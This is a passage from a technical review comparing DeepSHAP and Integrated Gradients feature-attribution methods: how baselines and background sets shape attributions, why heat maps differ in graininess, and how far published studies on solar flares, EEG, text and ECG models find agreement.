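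Correlation can fail to show differences caused by the baseline. When the outcome is a sum of separate effects, changing the baseline adds the same constant to a feature's attribution in every case, which doesn't change the correlation. Every baseline would therefore get a perfect score on the true function.

Rankings within a single case are much more sensitive to the baseline. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2. For the case (1, 2), a zero baseline gives credits of 1 and 2, but the average baseline gives 1 and 0. x₂ goes from having the most credit to having none, although the correlations over the whole dataset are perfect with either baseline. Koenen and Wright found a similar pattern in COMPAS, a real dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For each feature, the attributions from all methods except plain gradients correlated highly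 across people, but these methods ranked the features differently for individual people.

A second experiment tested rankings directly. Koenen and Wright used 20 features, only 10 of which affected the outcome, and checked whether those 10 had the largest absolute attributions in each case. They measured success with the F1 score, which here is the share of the top ten features that affected the outcome, and averaged the scores over 500 repetitions.

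In this comparison, the background-set methods did clearly better than Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, even when those two used the feature averages as their baseline. Koenen and Wright suggest that a single baseline may shift the attributions and disturb the ranking, or that averaging over many baselines may give irrelevant features lower scores.

A squared effect shows how such a shift arises. If x₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2 and contributes x₃² to the outcome, its average contribution is 1, but its average value, 0.5, contributes only 0.25. When x₃ = 1, its contribution equals the average, so its credit is about 0 with a large background set. With the average baseline, its credit is 0.75, and it is too high by the same amount for every other value of x₃.

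DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule was the most reliable method in the ranking test. It differs from Integrated Gradients with one baseline in both the background set and how it divides credit, so its success can't be attributed to the background set alone. Plain gradients were also very good at finding the relevant features when effects were linear, even though they failed the correlation test. Identifying features that matter in general is evidently a different task from measuring their contributions to one prediction.

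Koenen and Wright conclude that the disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines". Their data had no interactions or correlated features, and they trained only dense networks on regression problems. They consider the restriction to regression minor because most methods explain a classifier's raw score, and this argument is reasonable for logits. The lack of interactions is more serious because it removes a main reason DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients differ.

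### Filling the missing cell

A fair comparison varies the baseline and the method of dividing credit separately. That requires a version of Integrated Gradients with a background set. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) supplied one, Expected Gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

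Expected Gradients estimates the average of Integrated Gradients over all the baselines in a background set D. Each step draws a baseline x′ from D and a random point on the line from x′ to the input, then computes one gradient. The estimate approaches the true average as the number of draws grows. The attributions in that average add up to the output at the input minus the average output over D, the same total as DeepSHAP's. Like Integrated Gradients, the method is implementation invariant.

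The other missing comparison is simple, because DeepSHAP with a single baseline is DeepLIFT. Deng and colleagues' general Taylor framework applies the same averaging over baselines to Integrated Gradients, the Rescale rule and the Shapley value, so a background set can be used with any of the three.

The network g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) at (3, 1) shows why all four combinations are worth computing. The single baseline here is (0, 0), and the background set adds (3, 0):

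| Way of dividing credit | Single baseline | Background set |
|---|---|---|
| Path integral | Integrated Gradients: 1.5, −0.5 | Expected Gradients: 0.75, −0.75 |
| Propagation rule (Rescale) | DeepLIFT: 2, −1 | DeepSHAP: 1, −1 |

The usual comparison is between Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, in opposite corners of the table, where the credit to x₁ falls from 1.5 to 1. Across each row, changing the baselines lowers this credit by 0.75 or 1. Down each column, switching to the Rescale rule raises it by 0.5 or 0.25. The two effects partly cancel, so the usual comparison understates the effect of the baseline. In other examples they could reinforce each other.

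With the same background set, the remaining gap between the methods is an average of single-baseline gaps:

$$\mathrm{DeepSHAP}_i - \mathrm{EG}_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D}\big[\mathrm{Rescale}_i(x;x') - \mathrm{IG}_i(x;x')\big]$$

Gaps with opposite signs cancel in this average, so a background set can bring the methods closer even if they disagree considerably for individual baselines. In the example, they differ by 0.5 on each feature for the baseline (0, 0) but agree for (3, 0), so the average gap is 0.25.

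Chen, Lundberg and Lee's CIFAR-10 test covers all four cells, but they used it to compare baselines and did not measure how far the methods differed. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024), Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues compared the two cells in the top row, using a classifier that separates simulated signs of a hypothetical heavy particle from ordinary collisions. They ran Integrated Gradients from a vector of zeros and from about 200 ordinary collisions, then retrained the network on only the highest-ranked features from each run. With fewer than about 15 features, the network was more accurate when they had been chosen using ordinary collisions as baselines. The top five features from the zero baseline also omitted two that the physicists expected to matter: the momentum of a particle called a lepton and the missing energy.

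### Investigating a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for deciding whether two attribution methods really disagree:

1. Check that both explain the same output and use the same features, for instance individual pixels and not regions.
2. Compare the baselines and the ways in which the methods represent absent features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more computation.
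4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks find no mismatch.

For DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients, the second step means using the same background images for both methods, not just the same number of random ones. Otherwise, part of the difference between their attributions comes from differences in the images sampled for each.

More integration steps or random draws bring Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients closer to their exact values, but more baselines don't remove the error from DeepSHAP's Rescale rule. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline, but its attributions can differ from the Shapley values even for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

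Sarpong and Commey also state a stricter principle, that a disagreement between methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path and a way of representing absence. Taken literally, this would rule out most comparisons between DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients, because the Rescale rule doesn't follow a path through the input space. The four steps are more practical because they allow the methods to differ in the one respect under study.

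### No baseline is neutral

Using the same baseline for both methods shows whether the algorithms themselves disagree, but not which baseline to use. Mamalakis and colleagues argue that a regression model needs different baselines for different questions, whereas a classifier's classes already provide the alternatives for comparison. They therefore think one baseline with no information about any class should be enough for a classifier, which is in line with Sundararajan and colleagues' original advice.

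Such a baseline is hard to identify. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, point out that an input that looks neutral to a person may not have a score near zero, and that several inputs may score exactly zero. The second problem matters because the choice among those inputs can change the credits. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the score gives no reason to prefer one of them as the baseline. But for the input (2, 1), x₁ and x₂ receive credits of 4/3 and 2/3 with the first baseline, 1 and 1 with the second, and 2 and 0 with the third.

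Zero can also carry information. In Bardhan and colleagues' particle data, an angle of zero is a specific direction, and some features can't be zero. Gradient times input doesn't avoid this problem, because it has no baseline setting but implicitly uses zero, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes. For brain recordings, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) tried both a flat signal and random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data. Either could reasonably count as absence, since the flat signal represents no activity and the noise represents activity without its usual pattern over time.

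Background sets reduce the dependence on one arbitrary baseline, and *FRInGe* (2026) describes averaging over baselines as a common remedy. But they can give very dark and very bright pixels an advantage over grey ones, because both methods multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline. If brightness in the background images is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a black pixel differs from them by 0.5 on average and a mid-grey pixel by only 0.25.

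Sarpong and Commey conclude that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers leave their baseline unreported or present the result as the only correct one. This seems right, because different comparisons can be useful for the same person. An insurer may want to compare the 74-year-old man with the whole population, in which case his age counts heavily. His doctor may prefer to compare him with other older men, because he can become more active but not younger. Both DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients can make either comparison.

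## Contrast and spatial spread of the heat maps

People often report that DeepSHAP's heat maps look cleaner, while those from Integrated Gradients look grainier or more diffuse. The evidence is usually a pair of images made with different baselines, as in two papers on solar flares, so it's hard to tell whether the difference comes from the algorithms.

### Solar flares

A solar flare is a burst of radiation from the Sun that can disrupt satellites and power grids. Astronomers grade flares A, B, C, M or X, and each class is ten times as strong as the one before. Flares come mainly from active regions, which are patches of strong magnetic field. In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Solar Flare Prediction with post hoc Attention*, Pandey, Angryk and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict whether a flare of class M or above would occur within 24 hours. Its input was a magnetogram, an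 image of the magnetic field across the Sun's whole visible face.

The network was adapted from AlexNet, an image classifier, and used 63,649 hourly magnetograms from 2010 to 2018, of which 9,000 preceded a strong flare. It flagged about 90% of the images that preceded X-class flares and 66% of those that preceded M-class flares. It raised false alarms for 18% of the other images.

The researchers explained two predictions with DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a coarse map from the last convolutional layer with pixel-level gradients:

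- **A correct prediction.** An X1.4 flare erupted in September 2011, about 5.5 hours after the magnetogram. All three methods marked the small active region at the Sun's edge that produced it, although other regions were in view. Pandey and colleagues judged that DeepSHAP and Guided Grad-CAM gave finer detail than Integrated Gradients "by suppressing noise".
- **A false alarm.** In January 2014 the network gave a probability of about 0.97 for a strong flare, but the flare that followed 18 hours later only reached C7.1. All three methods marked the region it came from. The researchers did not comment on noise in this case.

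A companion paper, *Explaining Full-disk Deep Learning Model for Solar Flare Prediction using Attribution Methods* (Pandey, Angryk and Aydin, 2023), repeats the comparison with VGG-16, a deeper network. It makes the same remark about noise for an X4.9 flare and describes "smoothed details" for a false alarm over a C8.5 flare, but makes no similar remark for an X2.3 flare. Across both papers, DeepSHAP looked cleaner in three of five cases, all judged by eye. Guided Grad-CAM received the same praise each time, so Shapley values can't fully explain the cleaner maps.

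The companion paper also used different baselines for the two methods, an all-zero image for Integrated Gradients and a set of background samples for DeepSHAP. The AlexNet paper describes this arrangement as typical.

An all-zero image is an odd baseline for a magnetogram. The original measurements run from about −4,500 to +4,500 gauss, and the image files store them as brightness values from 0 to 255. If zero field falls in the middle of that scale, the quiet parts of the Sun are mid-grey, and the all-black baseline represents an extremely strong negative field everywhere. Every quiet pixel then differs from the baseline by half the brightness range, so Integrated Gradients multiplies any noise in that pixel's gradient by a large number. DeepSHAP multiplies by a number that is usually small, because most of its background magnetograms are also grey at that pixel.

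This could explain the grain even if both methods divide credit in the same way. The explanation holds only if preprocessing didn't move zero to mid-grey, and Pandey and colleagues didn't test it. Running Integrated Gradients from DeepSHAP's background magnetograms would show whether it is correct.

### Measuring spread

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, is a common measure of spread. Take the absolute attributions of d features and sort them from smallest to largest, a₁ to a_d. Then

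$$G = \frac{2\sum_{k=1}^{d} k\,a_k}{d\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_k} - \frac{d+1}{d}$$

For the attributions (1, 0, 0, 0), the sorted list is 0, 0, 0, 1, so G = 8/4 − 5/4 = 0.75, the highest possible value for four features. Four equal attributions give G = 0. A higher G means fewer features hold most of the attribution.

The Gini coefficient does not depend on where the pixels are. A row with attributions (1, 1, 0, 0) and one with (1, 0, 1, 0) both score 0.5, though the second looks grainier. Total variation captures this difference by summing the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which gives 1 for the first row and 3 for the second. One could measure contrast by dividing the average absolute attribution inside an active region by the average outside it. Any of these measures would have made the solar comparison more informative.

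Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) computed Gini coefficients for both methods in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. The averages were nearly identical for logistic regression on mushroom and spam datasets. This is expected because the two methods agree exactly on a model with a single activation function if they use the same baseline.

They also trained image classifiers on pictures altered slightly to cause as much error as possible, a technique called adversarial training. On handwritten digits, it raised the average coefficient by 0.06 for both methods and lowered accuracy by 0.8%. On pictures of clothing, it raised the coefficient by 0.06 for Integrated Gradients and 0.08 for DeepSHAP, and lowered accuracy by 4.7%. So spread also depends on the network, and a diffuse map can accurately represent a network that relies on many weak features.

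Integrated Gradients is sometimes the more concentrated method. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, its coefficient over 19 electrodes was 0.226, compared with 0.185 for DeepSHAP. A higher coefficient means more concentration, but the paper's text wrongly describes the lower figure as more concentrated.

For text, *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) reports that, for a RoBERTa transformer trained to detect toxic comments on news sites, SHAP concentrated attribution on a few explicit words while Integrated Gradients spread it over the context. However, the paper describes its version of SHAP as model-agnostic and never mentions DeepSHAP, which isn't model-agnostic because it needs access to the network's layers. The printed examples also show the two methods on different comments, with SHAP applied to one toxic comment and one false alarm,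 and Integrated Gradients to a harmless comment. The results may be informative about Shapley values in general, but they aren't evidence about DeepSHAP.

### One set of attributions, four pictures

Software has to turn three colour attributions per pixel into one brightness, and there are several ways to do it. Suppose an image has four pixels with these attributions:

| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue | Sum |
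|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Here are four ways to draw them:

| Display | A | B | C | D | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum the channels, show only positive values | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Sum the channels, take the absolute value | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Take absolute values, then sum the channels | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.41 |
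| Sum, take the absolute value, cap at 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.35 |

The first version of the map looks sharply focused on pixel A. In the last version, pixel C is as bright as A, even though C lowered the score. Pixel B is black if the software sums its channels before taking absolute values, because the channels cancel, and fairly bright if it takes absolute values first.

Heat maps often cap attribution values at the 99th percentile. In a magnetogram of 512 by 512 pixels, the top 1% is about 2,600 pixels, which might include an entire small active region. The cap then removes the contrast within the brightest part of the map and makes the rest look brighter. Comparisons of DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients should use the same display settings for both.

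### Where grain comes from

Some of the grain reflects real fluctuations in the network's gradients. A ReLU network is linear within small zones of the input space, so its gradient is constant inside each zone and jumps at the boundary. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that in deep networks these jumps can make the gradient resemble white noise, an effect known as shattered gradients.

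Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found in *Guided Integrated Gradients* that averaging gradients along a line often leaves much of this noise in place. For one photograph, the output hardly changed after the first 30% of the line from black to full brightness, yet the gradients stayed large. Most of their size came from components unrelated to the line's direction. Gradients at different points also tended to be similar, so these irrelevant components added up instead of cancelling.

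Completeness can't prevent bright specks in a heat map. Large positive and negative attributions can cancel in the total, but a map of absolute values shows both as bright.

DeepSHAP uses only the two end points, so jumps between them don't enter its calculation directly. This doesn't by itself remove noise or explain DeepSHAP's cleaner maps, because the two methods agree exactly when there is one hidden layer. In deeper networks they can differ, but the formulas don't guarantee that DeepSHAP's map will be smoother.

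The baseline affects how grainy the map is through the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A black baseline gives black pixels no attribution, however noisy their slopes are, so an object on a black background can get a very clean map. For a handwritten digit, this alone leaves most of the map blank. But a black baseline also causes the bias against dark objects that appeared in the CIFAR-10 test and that Goh and colleagues noticed too.

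Averaging over many baselines also reduces noise. If the noise were independent across baselines, 100 baselines would cut it to a tenth. In practice the reduction is smaller, because every line from a baseline ends at the same input. Goh and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients from images of random noise and measured the roughness of each map with a version of total variation that also uses shrunken, blurred copies of the map. On DenseNet121, an image classifier, roughness fell from 1.62 with one noise image to 1.39 with twenty. Averaging can therefore smooth a map even without DeepSHAP's rules.

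A background set can put attribution on empty areas of an image. For example, a network might recognise a handwritten zero partly by its empty centre. With a black baseline, the centre gets no attribution because it matches the baseline. If half of the background digits have ink there, the centre differs from them by half the brightness range on average, so it can receive attribution. The resulting map is more diffuse, but it includes the empty centre that the network uses.

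### Smoother versions of Integrated Gradients

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the grain. Guided Integrated Gradients does so by changing the path:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the slope for every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and add each one's slope times its change to its attribution.
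4. Repeat until the image is complete.

The method delays changing pixels with steep slopes because their slopes may be smaller later on. It keeps completeness and implementation invariance. However, each step depends on the one before, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel. The path also depends on the network, and Kapishnikov and colleagues leave open whether the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions, as they do for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

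A path that strays too far from the straight line can produce poor attributions. On retinal scans for diabetic eye disease, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well the attributions distinguished the areas marked by human annotators from the rest of the image. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Integrated Gradients scored 0.833, while the guided version scored 0.619, below a simple edge detector at 0.643. Forcing the guided path back to the straight line at 20 points raised its score to 0.863.

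SmoothTaylor, the method that Goh and colleagues propose, has no path. It makes R copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages over these copies z:

$$\mathrm{ST}_i(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\big)\,\frac{\partial f(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}$$

With SmoothTaylor, the analyst chooses an amount of noise instead of a baseline. Averaging does nothing if the noise is too small to move the copies out of the same linear zone, but too much noise makes the linear approximation behind the formula inaccurate. SmoothTaylor also isn't exactly complete, because its attributions add up only approximately to the output at x minus the average output at the copies. The derivation assumes that this difference is close to zero, so a SmoothTaylor map doesn't divide up the 9-point difference in output between the goldfinch photograph and a black image.

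*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* returns to the idea of a path, but adds large shapes before fine texture. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits the difference between input and baseline into simple patterns and ranks them by size. On ImageNet, its scores on DiffID, the pixel test described earlier, were higher than those of the other path methods:

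| Classifier | Integrated Gradients | Guided version | Spectral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.251 | 0.342 |
| VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.374 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.378 |

The spectral version took 16% longer than ordinary Integrated Gradients. It works best on natural images, where the largest patterns tend to be meaningful shapes. In a small test on text, it came close to Integrated Gradients only with settings that made its path nearly straight.

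The method violates the usual symmetry axiom, although the paper describes it as keeping all of Integrated Gradients' axiomatic guarantees. For example, an image might have rows (1, 2) and (1, 0), a black baseline, and an output equal to the product of the two left-hand pixels. These pixels are interchangeable and have equal values, so each should get ½, as it does under Integrated Gradients. With the paper's recommended setting, the spectral path gives 0.06 to the top pixel and 0.94 to the bottom one. Along the path, the top pixel's value rises to 1.16 before falling back to 1. The paper proves a different kind of symmetry, in which the map rotates or flips with the image if rotating or flipping images never changes the output.

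None of these three papers compares its method with DeepSHAP, so it's unclear whether DeepSHAP's heat maps would still look cleaner than those from an improved version of Integrated Gradients.

### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

A map can be clean because the method has removed noise or because it has removed information. Goh and colleagues measured smoothness and sensitivity separately. To test sensitivity, they replaced the highest-ranked parts of 1,000 photographs with random pixels and tracked how quickly the classifier's score fell. Lower numbers are better in both columns, and these are the results for DenseNet121:

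| Method | Score remaining | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 23.63 | 1.52 |
| Integrated Gradients, one noise baseline | 21.51 | 1.62 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 noise baselines | 21.43 | 1.39 |
| SmoothTaylor, tuned for sensitivity | 19.55 | 1.14 |
| SmoothTaylor, tuned for smoothness | 22.14 | 0.99 |

Replacing the black baseline with a single noise image made the maps rougher but better at finding influential pixels. Averaging over 20 noise images then made them much smoother and hardly changed their sensitivity. The smoothest maps were less sensitive than the rougher maps from noise baselines. SmoothTaylor's best sensitivity score is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the amount of noise for each image by minimising that same score.

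Kapishnikov and colleagues' results on Open Images, a collection of labelled photographs, show a similar gap between what people would mark and what the network responds to. One of their measures compares maps with human annotations. The other reveals only the highlighted parts of the image and measures how well the network's probability recovers. Higher is better for both:

| Method | Match with annotations | Recovery of the probability |
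|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.606 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.572 | 0.694 |
| Guided version, straight line not enforced | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| Guided version, 20 fixed points | 0.639 | 0.701 |

The edge detector matches the annotations better than Integrated Gradients does, so judging the maps only by how neatly they outline objects would rank it higher, even though it does not use the network. The unrestricted guided version of Integrated Gradients also matches the annotations better, but its maps correspond less well to what the network needs to recognise the image. With 20 fixed points, the guided version improves on both measures, so reducing noise can help.

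Smoothing is especially risky when the evidence covers a small area. On the retinal scans, averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of each image lowered its match with the annotations from 0.833 to 0.637. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser maps suit these images better. The same could be true of a small active region at the edge of the Sun, where DeepSHAP's smoother map might be an improvement or might have lost something the flare classifier used.

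## How often published comparisons find agreement

Published comparisons of DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients range from nearly identical rankings to nearly unrelated ones, partly because researchers measure agreement differently. In the first solar-flare case, both methods marked the same active region, but one map looked grainier than the other. The maps agree on which region mattered, though someone comparing them pixel by pixel might not call that agreement.

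### What counts as agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what would make them say that two explanations disagree. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned opposite signs, and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features. The paper turns these answers into measures that look only at the k features with the largest absolute attributions:

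- Feature agreement, or top-k overlap, is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.

Rank correlations use all the features. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's compares features two at a time. If the methods put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, and there are d features and no ties, then

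$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Suppose one method gives four features the attributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) and another gives them (0.3, 0.5, 0.15, 0.05). Only the first two features have changed places:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Top-two overlap | 1 |
| Sign agreement, top two | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement, top two | 0 |

The same two explanations can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how agreement is measured. If the second method gave one of the top two features −0.5 instead of 0.5, the top-two overlap would still be 1, but sign agreement would drop to ½.

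Kendall correlations also tend to be lower than Spearman correlations for the same data. If two sets of scores are jointly normal, a Kendall correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.57, and 0.81 corresponds to 0.95.

Top-k overlap depends heavily on k. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared six methods, including Integrated Gradients and Partition SHAP (a different method from DeepSHAP), on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Pairs of methods with low or medium agreement agreed more as k increased. Some of that increase is expected by chance, because the texts averaged 21 words, and two random rankings of 21 words share about 10% of their top two and 48% of their top ten.

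Kamp and colleagues then let k vary, counting only words whose attribution was above the text's average and higher than both neighbours'. This selected an average of 7.3 words for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. It raised the agreement of Integrated Gradients with the other methods by no more than 0.04. A small fixed k can therefore slightly understate how well a method agrees with the others if it spreads its attribution over more words.

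Nearly all of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues asked said that attribution values from different methods aren't comparable. Values from DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients are more comparable than most, because with the same baselines both methods divide the same total in the same units. A study of the two could therefore report how much their values differ as well as how their feature rankings differ.

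### Recurrent networks and transformers

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared the two methods directly on five text tasks. They used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. The baseline was the padding token, a filler that software adds to short texts. These are the average Kendall correlations between Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP over 500 test examples per task:

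| Task | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Question pairs (Quora) | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.22 | 0.07 |

On SST-2, the two networks had similar accuracy (83% and 84%), but the attribution methods ranked about 90% of word pairs in the same order for the BiLSTM and only 52% for DistilBERT, close to the 50% expected by chance.

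The disagreement seems to come more from DeepLIFT's propagation rules, which may not properly handle the products and softmaxes in a transformer, than from the baseline. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agreed just as poorly on DistilBERT, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.22. Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients, which divide credit the same way, had correlations from 0.39 to 0.55.

Multiplication may also explain why the BiLSTM did worse on pairs of texts. For those tasks, its last layers receive the product and the absolute difference of the two texts' summaries. DistilBERT processes each pair as one long text, and it did no worse on pairs than on film reviews.

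The correlations between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, which is odd because the two would be the same method if the padding token were the only baseline. The DeepSHAP runs probably used some other baseline or setting as well.

Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem" for conflicts between explanation methods, but they tested KernelSHAP instead of DeepSHAP. On photographs, Integrated Gradients and a noise-averaged gradient method had a rank correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels, while KernelSHAP and LIME, another sampling method, reached 0.90 over whole regions. The two pairs contain different methods, so we can't assume feature size explains the whole difference. Even so, methods with a pixel-level correlation near zero could agree about which objects matter.

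They also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### Two studies of depression

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results when they applied both methods to networks they had trained to recognise major depression from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

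*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used recordings from 140 people, half of them with depression. The researchers used InceptionTime, a convolutional network for time series with six main blocks. Each input was a two-second window from 19 electrodes, or 7,600 numbers. They divided the people into five groups and trained five networks, testing each on the group left out of its training. On average, the networks classified 91% of the people correctly.

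DeepSHAP used 40 random training windows as baselines in each fold. Integrated Gradients used 100 steps, from either a flat signal or random noise. For each method, the researchers averaged the absolute attributions over time, then over each person's windows, and finally over the folds. That left one number per electrode, and they compared the resulting rankings:

| Pair | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
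| Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients and permutation | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM and permutation | 0.87 |
| DeepSHAP and each of the other methods | 0.36 to 0.44 |

Permutation shuffles one electrode's signal across recordings and measures how much the predicted probability falls. The correlation between DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients falls within the range in the table's last row, so they ordered roughly 70% of electrode pairs the same way. Both still highlighted the same four electrodes on the right side of the head (T4, T6, O2 and F4), so a top-k measure would probably have shown closer agreement.

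The study suggests that DeepSHAP's results differ because of its Shapley-based assumptions. That's possible, but the two methods also used different baselines and explained different windows: 4,000 test windows for DeepSHAP and 4,000 true positives (correct detections) for Integrated Gradients. The baseline is a less likely explanation because changing it for Integrated Gradients left the ranking fairly stable, although neither alternative baseline resembled a set of real recordings.

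The five methods' Gini coefficients fall between 0.185 and 0.234, out of a possible 0.95 for 19 electrodes. On the usual scale, values this low mean that each method spreads its attribution fairly evenly, so small differences can reorder many electrodes. The study's text misreads these coefficients. Its wording would be correct on a reversed scale, and the study gives no formula, but all five methods would then concentrate their attribution on a few electrodes, which doesn't fit the broad profiles that the study describes.

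Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *E-MDD*, found a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients. The methods shared 17 of their top 20 features out of 512, while two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one on average. DeepSHAP's background set contained 164 short recordings, four from each of 41 people.

The main difference from the first study is that Huang and colleagues applied the attribution methods only to a small classifier. Its input was the output of a large pretrained network, which they left unchanged. The classifier has only two hidden layers of ReLUs, so it has far fewer places than InceptionTime where a unit can switch on or off and make the methods differ. The high correlation does not show whether the methods would agree on the raw EEG signal.

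### A gap that theory can explain

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as thousands of features that are mostly zero. They then trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive.

For a linear classifier, DeepSHAP's exact linear counterpart and Integrated Gradients necessarily gave identical rankings. For a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs, the Spearman correlation between DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients was 0.62 over 116 features. On such a network, DeepSHAP's Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients agree exactly when they use the same single baseline. Here, DeepSHAP averaged its attributions over 100 baseline sentences, while Integrated Gradients used the mean of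 those sentences as its baseline. Apart from a small numerical error, this difference should account for the whole drop from 1 to 0.62.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also averaged signed attributions over 2,000 sentences, so positive and negative values cancelled. They drew the 100 background sentences at random from the same dataset. With one hidden layer, swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every DeepSHAP attribution, so the expected average is zero for every feature. The DeepSHAP ranking then depends largely on which sentences were in each sample. Integrated Gradients attributions from a mean baseline don't cancel as completely in a nonlinear network. Both depression studies avoided this problem by averaging absolute values for their rankings.

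### Single cases, averages and retrained networks

Averaging over many cases can hide disagreement about each one. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients on sleep recordings. The two methods agreed very strongly on which signals mattered most overall, but for most signals they agreed only weakly on when the signal mattered. Koenen and Wright's results for individual defendants support the same conclusion. A doctor who wants to explain one patient's result needs to know how well the methods agree on individual cases.

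In *Signal or noise*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained 90 convolutional networks on electrocardiograms, ten for each of nine diagnoses, and compared individual heat maps from twelve attribution methods. Among the methods that use a baseline, correlations ranged from 0.34 for DeepSHAP to 0.96 between Expected Gradients and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. The paper suggests that DeepSHAP may be less stable on this kind of data or less suited to it.

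Arends and colleagues also retrained a network on the same data from different starting weights. The maps from a single method typically had an average correlation of 0.41 to 0.65 between training runs. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained up to 100 networks per dataset that differed only in their starting weights. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable, but their attributions usually varied widely. A correlation of 0.5 between two methods may therefore be no worse than the correlation between two training runs explained by one method.

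### Which conditions go with agreement

The direct comparisons, including the climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues, look like this side by side:

| Data | Network | Baselines: Integrated Gradients / DeepSHAP | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature maps (Mamalakis and colleagues) | Two small hidden layers | Same for both | By eye | Almost identical |
| Learned EEG features (Huang and colleagues) | Two hidden layers | Not stated / 164 recordings | Spearman, overall ranking | 0.95 |
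| Language-model features (Xie and Al-Moubayed) | One hidden layer | Mean of 100 sentences / the 100 sentences | Spearman, overall ranking | 0.62 |
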